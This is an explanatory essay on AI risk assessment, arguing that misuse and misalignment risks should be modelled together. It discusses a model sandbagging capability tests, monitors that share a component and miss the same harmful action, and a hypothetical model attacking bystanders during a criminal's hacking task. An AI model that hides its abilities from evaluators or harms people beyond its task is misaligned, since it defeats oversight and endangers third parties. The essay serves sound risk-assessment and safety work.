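Misalignment could also make misuse estimates wrong even if the AI does nothing misaligned during an attack. The SaferAI risk models assume that tests show what an AI can do. Murray and colleagues point out that testers might not try hard enough to bring out an AI's abilities, or the AI might be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Either would lead to underestimates in every risk model that relied on the tests.

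Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk from misuse at 0.002, which is correct if its tests are accurate, but the true risk is 0.02 if the model is sandbagging. With a 10% chance of sandbagging, the overall risk is (0.9 × 0.002) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.0038, nearly twice the developer's estimate. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of underestimating an AI's abilities would matter more than any other parameter in a risk model that included it.

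Building more risk models wouldn't reveal the error. If nine models each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong in this way, the chance that all nine were wrong would be one in a billion. If they all depend on tests of the same AI, that chance is 10%.

Sandbagging is also a more ordinary way for misalignment to lead to misuse than a model that recruits criminals, since the model wouldn't need to contact anyone. If a model hid its capabilities during testing, its developer might underestimate it and release it with weaker safeguards, which would make it easier to misuse.

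### The case for simple models, and for several of them

Modeling every dependence would be one response to all these gaps, but Jackson and colleagues argue against it, partly because ten parameters already have 45 correlations. For the ransomware model that human experts worked on in the SaferAI project, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates with explanations and ranges. Asking for all 45 correlations at each level would add 225 more estimates.

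Experts are also hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine agreed to take part, enough for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, they used a language model to simulate five experts. For the same attack, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. Correcting for dependence would matter little next to that gap if it changed the total by a quarter, but would still be worthwhile if it raised the estimated probability of harm from both threats 100-fold.

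Many of the workshop participants preferred simpler models that aim for the right order of magnitude. They also thought many current estimates are best read as lower bounds, because analysts can model only a small part of what might go wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds good enough for comparing safety measures, but not for showing that a system is safe. But even comparisons can fail, as in the running example, where assuming independence made the estimate too low and ranked the least effective of three measures first.

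The workshop paper also recommends keeping several models side by side. Different questions may need different model structures. Analysts can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and can use any disagreement to find which assumptions matter. Agreement about which measure works best may be more useful than agreement about the size of the risk.

This is good advice as long as the models differ in the assumptions that matter. Ten models that all assumed independence would probably rank the same wrong measure first. A developer could instead run one model with independent threats and another with a plausible amount of dependence. Estimating the dependence more precisely becomes a priority only if the two models rank the safety measures differently.

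Averaging the models' results is harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where analysts give more weight to models that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, so any weights would depend on judgment.

### Company frameworks and the EU Code

AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly avoid probabilities. Typically, a company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests whether a new model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. This process avoids the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of misuse and misalignment as if they were independent, but it also doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, whether it involves one threat or both.

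Jackson and colleagues collected the companies' cyber thresholds from frameworks in use in 2025. Anthropic's covered "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The highest level in OpenAI's included a model that could find and develop serious new exploits "without human intervention". Google DeepMind's referred to "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks", where uplift means the extra help a model gives. Companies revise these frameworks, so the thresholds may have changed since.

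The differences in wording matter for combined threats. A test of whether a model can carry out an attack by itself is relevant to both misuse and misalignment, because the attack requires the same ability whether a person or the model initiates it. A test of uplift usually measures how much a model helps a person, so it may miss what the model could do alone. Jackson and colleagues criticize the frameworks for often not specifying whether they assess the model's raw ability or its ability when used by a particular kind of user.

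A company that sets a separate threshold for each type of risk may still examine combinations in its risk report on a particular model. A reader can check the report for a scenario that involves both misuse and loss of control, with at least a rough likelihood, because separate chapters on the two don't show that anyone considered them together. Google DeepMind was at least open in its 2025 safety plan about leaving defenses specific to combinations for later.

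The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers that sign it. According to the workshop paper, signatories with the most advanced models must model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods that the Code doesn't define. Murray and colleagues list the Code's four types of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly about misuse, while loss of control is close to misalignment.

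A developer can still model the risks together when they are listed separately, but without an agreed meaning for "state of the art", it is unclear whether a developer would have to. An earlier international text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, comes a little closer to treating the risks together. It puts a model's "propensities" and its "foreseeable uses and misuses" in a single list of things that assessors may consider, though it doesn't cover how they interact.

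Laws that define catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, such as California's Senate Bill 53, give developers a stronger reason to combine their estimates, because deaths count toward the threshold whichever threat caused them. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly probability of serious harm of up to 0.005. In the event tree for the running example, misuse alone leads to serious harm with probability 0.0014 and misalignment alone with probability 0.0009. If the misuse and misalignment teams each reported only their own figure and assumed the other was handling the combined path, both figures would be well within the limit. The combined path adds 0.0060, which brings the total to 0.0083 and puts it over the limit.

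### Keeping assessments separate but connected

There are still good reasons to assess misuse and misalignment separately. Each team knows what it is responsible for, and the two threats require different expertise. They also require different safeguards, since suspending a malicious user's account does nothing about a model that misbehaves for everyone. Data are scarce on each threat and even scarcer on both together, so a developer that combined the assessments into one large risk model might produce estimates that nobody could check.

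Two small additions would catch many of the interactions at a low cost. They are suggestions that follow from the earlier calculations, not established practice. The first is a register of shared causes, which both teams would use. The workshop paper proposes something similar, a record of the assumptions behind every parameter along with the evidence for each. The register would add which other assessments depend on the same assumption. It might include entries like these:

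| Shared cause | Effect on the misuse assessment | Effect on the misalignment assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model's weights | Attackers can remove the safeguards | The developer can't monitor the copy or shut it down |
| Staff switch off filters for a test | The filters no longer block harmful requests | The filters no longer block harm that nobody requested |
| The model sandbags in tests | Its help to attackers looks too small | Its ability to do harm by itself looks too small |
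| Two monitors use the same underlying model | Both may miss the same malicious request | Both may miss the same harmful action |

When one team changed an estimate because of something on the list, the other would have to check its own. Most workshop participants thought updates should happen when important new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Their examples included the release of a much more capable model and the discovery of a new kind of attack, either of which would be a reason to reopen the register.

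A register like this would also help an attacker looking for one weakness that defeats several barriers. The workshop participants favored sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. A developer could do this by telling outsiders that its two monitors share a component without naming the component.

The second addition is one joint scenario in every review. For example, a criminal gives a model a difficult hacking task, the model attacks bystanders the criminal never mentioned, and the developer's reviewers are too busy with the criminal to notice. The teams would need three new estimates: how likely the misalignment is given the misuse, how likely the barriers are to fail against both threats, and how much harm would result. Even at five levels of AI ability, they would need 15 estimates instead of 225.

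Rough answers could be enough, because in the running example the overlap between the threats raised the probability of serious harm only if the barriers were more than twice as likely to fail against both threats as against one. If the experts thought the barriers would work about as well as usual, and that the combined harm would be no more than the sum of the separate harms, the teams could go back to working separately. Otherwise, they would have a reason to test the barriers against both threats at once.

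One scenario can't represent every way the threats might combine, and a reassuring result could make a developer overconfident. The teams should therefore treat the scenario's probability as a lower bound on the risk from combined threats and choose a different scenario for the next review.
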